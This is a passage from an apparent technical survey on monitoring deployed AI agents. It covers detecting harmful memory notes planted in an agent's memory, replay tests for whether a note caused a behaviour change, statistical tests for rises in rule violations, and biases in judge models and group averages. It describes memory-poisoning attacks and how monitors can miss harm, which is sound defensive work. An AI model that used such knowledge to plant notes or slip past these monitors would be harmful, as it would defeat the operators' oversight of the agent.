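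On three collections of memory attacks against an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, this predictor caught 67%, 73% and 55% of the notes that changed behaviour, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the others. Claude Opus 5, given worked examples, caught 53%, 56% and 40%. But only about 4% of the notes in the third collection changed behaviour, so fewer than one in five flagged notes there would have done so. An operator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to replay the run.

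The paired replay supports a causal conclusion only if the rewriting changes nothing except the target note and both continuations reproduce the original conditions. Pan and colleagues also assume that the predictor's training runs are independent and that its errors approach zero as the training data grow. They discard pairs in which the rewriting failed to remove the suspected instruction or damaged useful content, so the results describe only the pairs they kept.

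Rewording a note may alter the agent's next action even if the meaning stays the same. An operator can measure this effect with a control replay that rewords a note without removing anything.

The method changes one note at a time and, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't capture interactions among notes. If two notes contain the same harmful instruction, removing only one may leave the behaviour unchanged, and the method would then fail to identify either as a cause. For an important incident, the operator can also replay the run with several notes removed together.

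### Testing for harm directly

Finding the cause of a change does not establish whether it is harmful. For that, the operator can give each run a loss, such as 1 if the agent broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, and test the average loss, which statisticians call the risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, aim to detect only those changes that raise a deployed model's risk by a sufficiently large amount. Dolin and colleagues build a similar tolerance into their test for worse performance. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the performance before and after, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable drop, their null hypothesis is

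$$M_0 - M_1 \le \tau$$

Improvements and harmless changes satisfy this hypothesis, however large they are.

Suppose the operator will accept an increase of up to 2 percentage points in the rate of rule violations. Graders find violations in 4 of 200 earlier runs and 12 of 200 later ones, a rise from 2% to 6%. The approximate one-sided 95% lower bound on the increase is 0.8 points. This is evidence of some increase, but not of one above the tolerance. With 16 violations in the later runs, the lower bound would be 2.4 points, and the test would reject the hypothesis that the increase is within the tolerance.

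The operator can also monitor the loss continuously. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies change detection to a bounded loss and finds that the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase, so a small rise in violations will take longer to detect than a large one.

Measuring a loss can require information that the agent's actions don't contain. For example, whether a command that deletes a directory is correct or harmful depends on whether the user asked for it. Someone has to compare the run with the request, or with the result the agent should have produced. A program can enforce some rules without human judgment, for instance by checking every command against a list of permitted directories. For most other harms, the operator needs labels from people or from a judge model with known accuracy.

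A judge that treats both samples alike cannot cause false alarms in a test for any change in behaviour, but it can cause them in a test for increased harm, because behaviour may change while harm stays the same. Suppose a judge wrongly reports violations in 10% of harmless runs that start with the shell and in no other harmless runs. If no run contains a violation and the share of runs that start with the shell rises from 20% to 30%, the reported violation rate rises from 2% to 3%. With enough runs, this increase will be statistically significant even though harm has not increased.

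An operator can correct the judge's violation rate by having people label a random sample of runs from each period. Suppose the judge reports violations in 8% of 2,000 current runs, and on the 200 that people labelled, its rate is 3 percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 5%. The operator needs to include the uncertainty from the 200 labels in the test and estimate the correction separately for each period, because a change in the agent's behaviour can change the judge's error rate.

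Labels may also arrive late. Dolin and colleagues describe substitutes that medical researchers use, such as hospital readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days, and warn that these can be noisy or become less reliable over time. An operator might similarly count how often users undo an agent's edits, but this number could fall because the edits improved or because users stopped checking them.

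A rise in risk doesn't show that the agent has got worse. If users bring harder tasks, failures can increase even if the agent handles each kind of task as well as before. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) addresses this with a method that attributes changes in a model's performance, rather than changes in its data, to causal mechanisms. The method requires the same kind of causal knowledge as other attribution methods, along with losses from both periods.

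An average loss can hide harm to a particular group of users, as Dolin and colleagues note for patients. Suppose the violation rate on hard tasks rises from 4% to 10% while the rate on easy tasks falls from 3% to 1%. If 75% of tasks are easy in both periods, the overall rate stays at 3.25%, so a test on the average would not detect the deterioration on hard tasks. The operator should choose the important groups in advance and label enough runs in each to test them separately.
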